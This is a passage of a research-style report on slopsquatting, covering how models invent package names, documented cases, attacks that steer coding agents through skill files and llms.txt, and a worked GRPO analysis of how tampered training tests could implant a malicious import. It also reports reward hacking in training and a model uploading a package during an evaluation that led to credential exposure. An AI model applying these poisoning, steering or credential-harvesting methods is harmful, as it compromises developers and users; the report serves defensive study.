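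*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) measured package hallucination in Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to Djire and colleagues, the rate depended on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request was. Churilov describes the paper's rates as comparable to those of the 2024 study for a partly overlapping set of models. Since the rate varies with how specific the request is, the choice of prompts can affect all of these measurements, and none of the prompt collections is a random sample of what programmers ask. Zheng and colleagues mention HFuzzer, a tool that generates coding tasks to provoke package hallucinations and that produced more distinct invented names than an earlier tool. A researcher or an attacker who searches for these errors will find more of them than an ordinary user encounters.

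### Agents that can look things up

All the package rates so far describe models that answer from memory. Coding agents can search the web, read documentation and run their code, so they have several chances to notice that a package does not exist. *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report by Park at the security company Trend Micro, describes a case in which an agent still failed to notice. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, wrote a small web application that crashed. It then advised installing a missing package, but that package did not exist on PyPI.

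Park also compared agents with models that had no such tools. Eleven models wrote solutions to 100 web-development tasks, each of which combined at least four specialised areas and called for the latest Python libraries. Most solutions contained no invented names, but those for tasks that required several new libraries sometimes contained two to four. Park then ran the ten tasks with the most invented names by hand in three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex produced roughly half as many invented names as the models had. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, produced fewer still. Some of its remaining errors were names taken from web pages about JavaScript and reused for Python.

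Better tools plausibly reduce the number of invented names, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done unusually badly on them. Some of those bad results were presumably chance, so the number of invented names would probably have fallen in a second run even without better tools. Park's method also takes names from import lines, so it may count valid names as invented. The report's example of an invented name is the correct import name of a well-known family of packages.

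A vendor's test of its own registry-lookup tool supports the same conclusion. Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* reports that ten models accepted between 0% and 87% of 30 known invented package names as real without the tool, and at most 3% with it.

### Old prompts and newer models

Churilov reused the 2024 prompts so that the results would be comparable. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. The prompts also cover questions and packages that were popular in 2023 or earlier, while programmers in late 2026 often work with newer software. Models can be very unreliable about new names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently trending repositories on GitHub, although an owner's name is often harder to guess than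 a package's. Churilov did not run a fresh set of prompts about recent packages, which would show how much the old ones understate the problem.

The choice of models adds further uncertainty. Churilov calls all five frontier models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. The paper dates all five releases to between October 2025 and March 2026, yet Park had already tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model was tested, because the company's service was supposed to be running V3.2 but returned the name of a V4 model during the same period. Churilov's rates describe five services tested in one week of April 2026, without search or registry lookups. Models released later in the year may have different rates.

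## How attackers register the names that people and models get wrong

Attackers were registering mistaken package names long before language models wrote code. Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting all work because an installer fetches whatever it finds under the name it receives. Each attack exploits a different kind of mistake, so attackers find the names in different ways, and stopping each attack takes different checks.

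| | Typosquatting | Dependency confusion | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose mistake | A person who mistypes or misremembers a name | A company whose installer looks for internal packages in the public registry | A model that gives a wrong name, and whoever installs it unchecked |
| How the attacker finds names | Misspells popular packages | Searches for internal names in leaked files | Asks models for code and collects names that do not exist |
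| Main cost | Almost nothing | Research on each company | Model queries, from about $11 for 40,000 answers |
| Check that catches it | Comparing a new name with popular ones | Fetching internal packages only from the company's own registry | Looking up who published the package, and when |

In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded harmless packages with misspelled names to several registries, and more than 17,000 computers ran their code. Criminals did the same with malware. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* dates typosquatting on npm to at least 2017, when an attacker published `crossenv`, which lacks the hyphen of the popular `cross-env`. Npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. That check suits typing errors, which are usually close to the intended name.

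In dependency confusion, the programmer types the right name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry but let their installers search the public one too. If an internal package is at version 1.2 and an attacker publishes version 99 under the same name on the public registry, some installers will choose the attacker's copy because its version number is higher. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described getting code onto machines at more than 35 companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and earning over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. Birsan found the internal names in leaked dependency lists, error messages and public code, which took separate research for each company. The public registry can't detect this attack because it has no record of the names that companies use internally.

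Slopsquatting is harder than typosquatting to catch by comparing names. Among the names that all five of Churilov's models invented, those one edit away from a registered package account for 58% of the mentions. A similarity check might stop some of those, so Durnas goes too far in writing that npm's check has nothing to compare invented names with, but many other invented names would pass. Checking whether the package exists works only until an attacker registers the name. After that, somebody has to look at who published the package and when.

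The attacks could also overlap, though this is speculative so far. If a company's code leaked into a model's training data, the model might suggest the company's internal package names to employees and outsiders. An attacker who registered names the model seemed to have invented would then sometimes take a real internal name without knowing it.

Bar Lanyado, who later worked at the security company Lasso, described the attack in 2023. Park credits the word "slopsquatting" ("slop" is slang for careless AI output) to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Larson suggested it in April 2025 in a conversation with Andrew Nesbitt, who posted it on Mastodon, where it caught on. They had been discussing registry logs of requests for packages that don't exist. A registry could use these logs to find the invented names that most need protection. An attacker who obtained them could skip questioning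 models, since every failed request contains a name that somebody tried to install.

### From questioning a model to running code

In slopsquatting, an attacker collects package names that models have invented and registers malicious packages under them. In Churilov's account, the attacker never contacts the victim or the company that runs the model.

Attackers can collect invented names cheaply. Churilov's queries to five models cost about $1,160 and produced 2,282 distinct invented names, or roughly 50 cents per name. Most of that was spent on the Anthropic and Google models. The 39,969 answers from DeepSeek cost $11.11 and contained 1,251 mentions of invented packages. Models invent some of the same names, so an attacker can use a cheap model to find names that more expensive ones also produce.

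An attacker can also choose questions that are more likely to make models invent names. All five models invented a larger share of names when they answered questions that another model had written from package descriptions than when they answered Stack Overflow questions. The pooled rates were 4.79% against 2.28% for the older half and 5.44% against 3.10% for the newer half. Anyone can generate more questions from package descriptions.

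Registries refuse some of these names. In April 2026 Churilov sent an early list of the shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. The PyPI team replied that its existing rules left 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov has since corrected the list but has not repeated the PyPI estimate, so the number of PyPI names now open to registration is unknown.

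A single registered name has only a small chance of appearing in any given answer. A name that all five models invented came up about 26 times in 199,840 answers, or about once in 7,700. If programmers asked such models a hypothetical million similar questions a day, the name would appear about 130 times a day, and only some of those programmers would install it. Attackers can make up for this by registering many names, because registration is free. The risk is also much higher for someone who asks a question that tends to produce the name, since some questions produce the same invented name every time.

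Registering an invented package name also removes the error that would have warned a programmer or coding agent that something was wrong. The install command now succeeds, so an agent that would have looked for an alternative has no reason to do so.

The attacker's code then runs during installation or at import. Durnas describes packages that contain no malicious code but list a dependency at a web address, and versions of npm before 12 download the malware from that address by default. The malware usually looks for credentials, including cloud passwords and the tokens that developers use to publish on npm. With a publishing token, the attacker may be able to release malicious versions of the victim's packages, which would reach people who have never used a language model.

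### What the known cases prove

In a complete case of slopsquatting, models would invent a package name before anyone registered it, the registered package would be malicious, and people or agents would install it because a model named it. None of the known cases below meets all three conditions.

| Case | Did models produce the name? | Was the package malicious? | Did models cause installations? |
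|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, repeatedly | No, a test | Unclear |
| `react-codeshift` | Very probably | No, a test | Yes, through copied instructions |
| `unused-imports` | Plausibly | Yes | Not shown |
| PhantomRaven | Reportedly | Yes | Not shown |
| npm campaign of August 2026 | No evidence | Yes | Not shown |
| One npm name in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

In the best-known test, Lanyado put 2,500 questions about Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby to several models and recorded which invented packages came up repeatedly, according to Simon Willison's blog entry *1st April 2024*. One was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool with that name, but users install it as part of the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package named `huggingface-cli`. Willison reports 30,000 downloads in the following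 three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and neither account explains the difference.

It is also unclear how many of these downloads came from models. The DeepLearning.AI article lists bad forum advice and user error as other possible causes. Anyone who knew the tool might guess that the package had the same name, much as people guess `sklearn`. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba project, listed `huggingface-cli`. Durnas treats that line as a copied model error, but a person could have written it from memory. Lanyado's test does show that a wrong name that models repeat can get thousands of downloads and enter a large company's documentation. From there, it can mislead people who never asked a model.

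Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found clearer evidence that agents act on invented names. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on npm. Eriksen writes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that nobody had published a package with that name before, yet 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to use it. Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, traces the name to a single upload of 47 skill files written by a language model, which had apparently merged two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the files into their own projects and even translated them into Japanese without noticing that the package did not exist.

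Eriksen's empty package then received only a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the skill files and running npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The case shows that a model has to invent a name only once. After that, the name sits in ordinary text files, where an agent will read it even if its own model would never have invented it. Retraining the model that made the mistake would not remove the name from those 237 repositories.

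People also produce unclaimed names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025 and getting an error because the package in the command did not exist. If an attacker had registered the name, npx would have asked for permission to install the package, and Eriksen admits that the answer would have been yes. So an unclaimed name in a project's instructions is not in itself evidence that a model wrote them.

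### Malicious packages with suggestive names

The package `unused-imports` was malicious, and npm has blocked it. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A model could easily drop the `eslint-plugin-` prefix, and Durnas uses the package as an example of slopsquatting, but acknowledges that nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name. A person could drop the prefix too, particularly since ESLint has long let users leave it out in their settings files. In early February 2026 the package still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that these came from models, outdated documentation or other packages that depended on it, but the download count doesn't show how many came from each.

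A larger campaign, PhantomRaven, used 126 malicious npm packages to steal developers' credentials. Daily Security Review's *PhantomRaven Campaign Exploits AI Package Suggestions to Get into Developer Systems* credits Koi Security with the discovery, reports over 86,000 downloads, and describes the campaign as slopsquatting. But many of the packages imitated real tools, including some from GitLab and Apache, and could deceive people as well as models. To show that the attackers took the names from models, researchers would need evidence that models produced them before the packages appeared.

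The biggest recent case also lacks that kind of evidence. In August 2026 an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracks 788 packages and uses the term slopsquatting in its title, but The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's researcher Paul McCarty as saying only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated misspellings. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a simpler explanation, that the attacker seems to have generated the names automatically by combining stock terms such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later") with other words.

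Dependency confusion would fit this campaign at least as well. The package that OpenSourceMalware analysed posed as a component for mobile payments, and Sonatype found that version numbers around 35 recurred. A company's installer might choose a public package with such a high version number over an internal one with the same name. This is an inference from the names and numbers, since no victim has reported a matching internal package. The malware installed a remote-control program on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. It started when a program imported the package, so npm's new block on installation scripts would not have stopped it.

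Download counts are weak evidence in all these cases, because security companies download new packages automatically. In an incident that Anthropic described in July 2026, one of its models uploaded a package to PyPI during an evaluation, and 15 outside systems fetched it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, one of them was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to test them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which sent the company's credentials to a place where the model could collect them. None of this required anyone to recommend the package, so a package with a few dozen downloads may have had no human users.

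### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov's study avoids part of this problem by starting from names that models are known to have invented. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately reported to PyPI and Socket the names that all five models had invented. The study came about because the list went into Churilov's public code repository by mistake the next day, and people could find it there until 7 November. The other invented names had never been public, so if attackers pick up names from published lists, they should have registered more of the listed names than of the others.

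The study did not detect attackers registering the names that models invented. Of the 2,282 names, somebody had registered 25 by 7 November, about six months after the models invented them. The 25 were 1 of the 104 public names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). For those 24, the median delay after the list became public was 89 days, and the shortest was 13 days.

A raw comparison could mislead, because names that all five models invent may differ from the rest in ways that affect registration. Churilov's main test compared them only with names that exactly four models had invented, and matched the two groups by frequency and length. Churilov fixed this plan before looking anything up in the registries. In the matched groups, none of the 87 public names and 2 of the 101 others were registered, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

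This result rules out a rush to register the public names, but not a small increase. Zero registrations out of 87 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so publication could have tripled a rate of 1% without the study detecting it. Churilov calculates that the test could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. The list also had few known readers, with 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository. A list that circulated among criminals might have had a different effect. Because the public names are the ones that every model invents, an attacker could also have found many of them for $11 without the list.

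The 25 registrations were a mixed group:

- One npm package contained malware, and npm had already replaced it with a placeholder.
- One was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation.
- One was the name from the public list. Churilov had printed it in an earlier version of the paper, and the package turned out to contain no code.
- The other 22 were packages with files that Churilov did not inspect.

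The malicious npm package is the closest thing to a documented case of slopsquatting. A model invented the name in April 2026, and an attacker later used it to register a package containing malware. The study cannot show that the attacker got the name from a model, or that anybody installed the package on a model's advice. Some of the 22 uninspected packages could also be malicious.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware before the study began. Thirteen were npm names that already had a security placeholder when the models suggested them. The other ten were PyPI names with older malware records, whose packages PyPI had removed. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone. The danger is smaller for the npm names, which nobody else can register while npm keeps its placeholders. The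 danger for the PyPI names depends on whether PyPI has put them on its list of prohibited names.

These earlier packages may have been typosquats rather than slopsquats. Typosquatters register names that people are likely to use by mistake, and models trained on people's writing may make the same mistakes. If so, models are directing users to old typosquats. The names may also have entered the training data through the malware itself or through reports about it. Churilov's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

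### Why registration does not prove intent

An invented name is usually a sensible name for a package that does what the user wanted, so an honest developer who writes such a package may well choose it. Developers also ask language models to help name projects, and a model might suggest a name it had already invented in answers to other people. Some of the 22 uninspected packages could have got their names in either way.

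Researchers and defenders also register invented names. Lanyado and Eriksen both did, and their packages looked in the registry much as an attacker's might before malware is added. The registry's records don't show whether an empty package is a protective reservation or belongs to an attacker who plans to add malicious code in a later version.

Malware in a package shows that the publisher was malicious, but not where the name came from. Better evidence would be a group of malicious packages whose names match one model's inventions far more often than chance would allow, or an attacker's own records. Churilov's study also lacks a comparison with plausible names that no model had invented. If people also register 1% of those within six months, the 25 registrations aren't evidence that anyone is watching what models invent. They do show that an unregistered name can be registered within weeks,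 so a list of nonexistent packages soon goes out of date.

### Exploiting an agent without training it

Attackers can target other things that coding agents fetch besides packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers code repositories or skills under names that models invent and fills them with instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 20–65% of trials on coding assistants and 40–100% of trials on general assistants. Attackers can also influence an agent's choice of package without waiting for it to make a mistake.

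Documentation written for agents can also contain unclaimed names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unregistered packages or web domains in the llms.txt files of 120 websites, registered some of them with harmless test packages, and received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour.

In Dependency Steering, the attacker edits a skill file so that an agent prefers the attacker's package during ordinary tasks. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that such edits made several open models use the package in their code much more often.

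All three attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so they stop working once the agent can no longer access the malicious repository, package or file.

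## How a tampered test suite can reward an import

If a model learned in training to import a malicious package, the habit would be part of its weights. It would therefore outlast any malicious file in a repository and affect everyone who used the model, including people who had never opened such a repository. An attacker could try to create this habit by tampering with the tests that score the model during training.

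The arithmetic of the training algorithm is exact, and published accounts describe how tests reach the companies that train models. The claim that the two would combine into a working attack is an inference.

### Who could change what passes

Whether an attempt passes depends on the task text and the software image as well as the tests. The task text influences what the model tries, and the image, the set of files each sandbox starts with, determines which imports succeed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, shows that the image can affect results without an attacker. If developers build a project with the correct solution already applied, traces of that solution can stay in the image, and agents pass the tests by recovering them. Agents also download the corrected code when the sandbox has network access. By the same logic, an image that lacked the usual library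 but contained an attacker's package would favour that package even if nobody had changed the tests.

Several groups of people could change one or more of these parts:

| Who | What they could change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells environments, or one of its contractors | Task text, tests and image | The buyer may check the tasks |
| A contributor to a shared hub | Everything in the environments they publish | A developer has to choose those environments |
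| A contributor to a dataset of tasks | Task text, and any tests stored with it | Developers may avoid unknown sources |
| A contributor to an open-source project | Code and tests that task builders later copy | The project's reviewers, and no say in which changes become tasks |
| Whoever supplies the image | Installed packages and settings | No direct control of the tests |

Commercial vendors provide much of this supply. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, list specialised startups and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. AI companies also build environments themselves. Vendors often deliver an environment as a Docker container, which packages the image with everything needed to run it. They may sell the same environment to several AI companies, because exclusive use costs about four to five times as much.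 One tampered task could therefore be used to train several companies' models. The interviewees also said quality control was the main obstacle to growth, because vendors must supervise many contractors who each write a few tasks.

Outside attackers can also reach vendors. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI services, and that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The breach may have exposed customers' datasets. There is no report that anyone altered a test, and stealing a company's data takes less access than changing what it ships. But someone who could write to a vendor's files might be able to change tests without the vendor knowing.

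An attacker might also reach the tests through an open-source project. Task builders often undo a past change to a real project, ask the model to make it again, and score the attempts with the tests that came with the original change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that such tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. If the original change added a dependency, its tests might pass only with that dependency installed. Someone who got such a change accepted into a popular project could influence a training task without contacting an AI company, but only if a task builder happened to pick that change.

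*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes two ways to poison a dataset. An attacker can publish poisoned code in public repositories and promote it until developers collect it, or can alter an existing dataset and redistribute it. Redistribution is less practical, according to the paper, because developers are unlikely to use datasets from sources they don't trust. It may be more practical for environments, which now have public sharing platforms.

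### A shared hub for environments

Prime Intellect runs one of these platforms, the Environments Hub. The company opened it to everyone in August 2025, after a private test in which more than 30 researchers and companies contributed (*Environments Hub*, 2025). By late October it had gathered over 400 environments and evaluations, partly by paying bounties for them, according to *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). The company now advertises more than 2,500 community environments (*Own Your Intelligence*). It says it aims to give open models access to training material that vendors otherwise sell to a few large laboratories.

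The Hub is also a Python package registry, according to Prime Intellect. Each environment is a Python package that declares its own dependencies and is distributed as a wheel. It contains the tasks, the tools the model may use and the reward function, according to *Verifiers*, Prime Intellect's documentation for the library used to build these environments. Contributors upload environments under their own accounts. Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment* states that anyone can then install them unless the contributor has marked them private. An environment may also depend on code that is in a Git repository but not on PyPI.

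The risks of ordinary packages therefore also apply to environments. Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment* says the install command fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another. If an attacker took over a contributor's account and published a new version, developers who had not specified a version would get it the next time they installed the environment. A changed dependency could have the same effect, even if the environment itself did not change.

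No public report describes a tampered environment on the Hub. Users can download and read an environment's source code, which they often cannot do with a vendor's private product before buying. An environment has no influence on a model until a developer trains on it, but developers do train on shared environments. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model using environments from the Hub, any of which can plug directly into the company's training software.

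Other organisations share environments in similar ways. OpenEnv packages them with Docker and distributes them through Hugging Face, whose *OpenEnv documentation* invites community contributions. OpenEnv's technical committee includes Microsoft, Nvidia, Mercor and Prime Intellect.

### What the attacker would gain

Ordinary slopsquatting takes little effort and requires no access to a model's training. Tampering with tests is worth the extra effort only if a model trained on them then recommends the package much more often than a model without that training would.

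A name that all five of Churilov's models invented appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If training made a model import the package in 1% of its answers, the package would appear 77 times as often. The attacker could also choose the name instead of using one that models already produce. *ImportSnare* (2025) similarly steered models towards package names its researchers chose, using documents that the models read while writing code. With that method, an attacker could prepare the recommendation first and upload the malicious package later.

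Someone who can alter an environment has simpler options than tampering with its tests. The developer runs the environment's code, so an attacker could use that code to try to steal passwords or model weights directly. Tampering with tests would appeal mainly to an attacker who wanted to reach the model's users, and they would have to wait for the developer to finish training and release the model.

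### Tests that require, favour or allow the package

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the earlier task of writing a function that returns the slope of the best-fitting line, and all eight functions give correct slopes. Seven use ordinary code and one imports the attacker's package, which is installed in the sandbox. What the model learns depends on how the tests treat that import.

If the tests require the package, the seven ordinary solutions fail and only the attempt with the import passes. If the tests favour the package, every attempt earns some reward, but the one with the import earns more. For example, if the reward is the share of tests passed and one test in ten depends on the package, ordinary solutions earn 0.9 and the attempt with the import earns 1. If the tests merely allow the package, all eight attempts earn 1.

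GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. As Verma explains, it subtracts the group's average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this gives when each attempt simply passes or fails. If p is the share of attempts that pass:

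advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

When the tests require the package, one attempt in eight passes, so p is 1/8. The pass has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −√(1/7), or about −0.38. The three sets of tests compare as follows:

| Tests | Reward without the import | Reward with it | Advantage without it | Advantage with it |
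|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the package | 0 | 1 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| Favour the package | 0.9 | 1 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| Allow the package | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A positive advantage makes an attempt's choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Tests that require the package therefore strongly reinforce the import and slightly discourage seven correct solutions.

The bonus has the same effect as the requirement because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When the other seven rewards are identical, the standard deviation is proportional to the bonus, so the division cancels the bonus's size. A bonus of 0.01 would also give an advantage of 2.65, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that real software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, and the import's advantage is then 0.875 if the tests require the package but 0.0875 if they add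 a bonus of 0.1 for importing it.

A bonus also matters less when the attempts differ in other ways. If four of the eight attempts fail outright, three ordinary solutions earn 0.9 and the import earns 1, the advantages are about −1.00 for the failures, 0.94 for the ordinary solutions and 1.16 for the import. Training still favours the import, but it mostly teaches the model to solve the task. As the model improves and fewer attempts fail, the bonus becomes the main difference within the group, so its effect grows.

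### Why merely allowing the import teaches nothing

Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are a special case, so tests that merely allow the package need a more general argument. Let a be the pass rate of attempts that import the package, b the pass rate of the others, and q the share of attempts that import it. The overall pass rate p is then qa + (1 − q)b. For pass-or-fail rewards, it follows from the GRPO formula that:

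average advantage of attempts with the import = (1 − q)(a − b) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

The sign of the result depends only on a − b. If the import does not affect whether an attempt passes, a equals b and the average advantage is zero. Chance could strengthen or weaken the habit slightly, particularly if the import is rare, but it would not consistently favour the attacker.

Allowing the import can still help an attacker by removing a penalty. When a missing package makes the attempt crash, a is 0 and the average advantage is negative. If the package becomes available, this penalty stops, and a model that already tended to write the name keeps doing so.

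The formula also shows that an attacker might not have to change any tests. Suppose the package works well, and attempts that use it pass 80% of the time while others pass 50%. If a tenth of the attempts use it, their average advantage is about 0.54. Untampered tests would then train the model to prefer the package, which is the right result if the package is safe. But these tests only check what the code returns and do not check who published its dependencies.

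Training does exploit differences of this sort when they arise by accident. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 controlled GRPO experiments on software tasks in which flawed tests could give full credit for incomplete work. Without the researchers' repairs, cumulative reward hacking (passing without doing the intended task) was 36.9%.

### The first import has to happen by chance

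If the tests require the package and none of the eight attempts in a group imports it, all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing the import, the chance that none of the eight does is 0.99 to the eighth power, or 92.3%. The remaining 7.7% of groups contain at least one:

| Chance of the import per attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one | Groups of 64 with at least one |
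|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,700 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |

These figures assume that every attempt with the import also solves the task. If only half do, the 7.7% falls to 3.9%.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to a training set and went through it five times, sampling eight responses per task each time. Their experiment did not involve packages, but a similar run with tests that required one would produce 1,000 poisoned groups of eight responses. About 77 of those groups would contain an import if the chance of one in each response stayed at 1%, but only about one group would if the chance stayed at 1 in 7,700. The chance would rise once the first few imports earned rewards, so later groups would contain more of them.

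The attack's success could therefore depend on the model already tending to invent the package name. If a task resembled a prompt that reliably produces the name, the model would write the import often enough for the reward to reinforce it. If the name were a random string of letters, the model might never write it.

Mentioning the package in the task text would also help, much as the edited skill files did for Liu and colleagues. *ImportSnare* placed text promoting a package among the documents a model consulted, and the attack succeeded in 67% of trials with GPT-4o and 51% with DeepSeek-R1. If a mention in the task text worked as well as *ImportSnare* did with GPT-4o, the model would learn something from about 96% of groups of eight attempts, because those groups would include attempts both with and without the import.

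But a model trained this way might learn to use the package only when the prompt mentions it. That is ordinary instruction-following, and it would be of little use to an attacker targeting people whose prompts don't mention the package. The attacker would need the import to become common while prompts mention the package and then persist after the mention is removed. None of the experiments on package names has tested whether that happens.

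### How fast the habit could grow

GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, so it reinforces each attempt with the import most strongly while the import is still uncommon. If one attempt in eight passes, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65. If seven in eight pass, each has an advantage of only 0.38, while the one attempt without the import has an advantage of −2.65, so training would by then strongly penalize leaving the import out.

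A cap in GRPO slows the process. According to Verma, it typically stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than about 20% of its previous value. If every useful update raised the import's probability by exactly that much, going from 1% to over 50% would take 22 updates. This is a rough estimate, because the cap does not hold exactly and updates to similar text can also affect the import.

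The second feature is a penalty that many developers include for departing from the original model. Mroueh analyses an idealised version of GRPO with this penalty and no cap, in which each round of training finds the best possible model before the next begins. If the success rate starts above zero, it settles at a higher value, which depends on the strength of the penalty, written β. If only imports can pass and 1% of attempts start with one, Mroueh's formula gives a success rate of 99.6% after a single idealised round when β is 1. When β is 5, the rate settles at only about 3%. Real training takes small steps and works from small groups, so neither figure is a forecast of what would happen in practice. But they show that a strong penalty could keep such imports rare even if the tests rewarded nothing else.

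Developers may also stop using a task once the model does well on it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks at a pass rate of around 70%. If the tests require the package, training on the task would then stop before the model imported it every time, but the habit would already be strong on that task.

### Tests that reject every honest solution

Almost every attempt fails a test that requires a package nobody would think to use. This is a practical weakness, because developers routinely remove such tasks, mainly to save computing time. INTELLECT-3's training software discarded groups of attempts that had all failed or all passed. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering tasks by pass rate again between stages of training, as the model improved. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success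 in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have at least one success 47% of the time with 64 attempts, and 72% of the time with 128.

Some developers also check that a task is solvable before training on it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 environments and removed those that failed a quality review or that a capable reference agent could not solve, leaving about 3,500. If the reference agent never imported the attacker's package, it would fail tests that required the package, and the check would remove the task.

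Tests written in good faith also often reject correct solutions, so a test that does this doesn't prove there was an attack. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific details of the code and rejected solutions that worked. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, and tests that enforced unstated details were among the main reasons. Both are benchmarks, not training sets, and the first audit deliberately chose difficult tasks. But SWE-bench Verified was curated and many companies relied on it, so similar flaws could plausibly get into training sets that receive less scrutiny.

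A bonus would pass these filters more easily. Ordinary solutions would earn most of the reward, so the reference agent would appear to succeed. The algorithm could still learn from the small differences in reward within each group. A developer who checked only whether tasks were solvable would see no problem.

### From the poisoned tasks to users' requests

The discussion so far covers only the tasks the attacker tampered with. The attacker benefits only if the model also imports the package for users, whose requests differ from those tasks. The rest of the argument is inference, supported in places by experiments on other kinds of behaviour.

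Most of the model's training tasks would be clean, and their effect depends on whether the package works in their sandboxes. If it doesn't, an attempt that imports it would crash, and in a group of eight where five other attempts pass, that attempt would get an advantage of −1.29. If there were 99 clean tasks for every poisoned one, and the model imported the package equally often in both, the penalties would outweigh the rewards by about 48 to 1, so the model would be unlikely to learn a general habit of importing the package.

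Clean tasks would offer much less protection if the package installed without trouble in their sandboxes, since the import would then go unpenalized. They would also offer little if the model never tried the import in them, because training can only penalize what the model does. Thousands of clean tasks about web pages might leave intact a habit that appears only in statistics programs. The proportion of poisoned tasks may therefore matter less than how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones.

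Some experiments with other implanted behaviours support this. Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned tasks were enough to implant a behaviour regardless of the size of the training set, although their sets contained only 8,000 to 13,000 examples. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) taught coding agents a harmful response to a trigger. They then used reinforcement learning to restore the agents' ordinary performance, and the response remained. The researchers ran both stages as the attacker. A developer who trained the agents on different tasks, without trying to preserve the response, might weaken it more.

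The habit also has to generalise to the right extent. An attacker would benefit most if the model imported the package whenever someone asked for the kind of program the package is supposed to help with. Users would rarely encounter the import if it stayed tied to the wording of the poisoned tasks, but they would soon question it if it appeared in every program, including unrelated ones such as a script for renaming files. Models do apply what they learn on training tasks to new ones, but no published experiment shows how far a rewarded import would spread.

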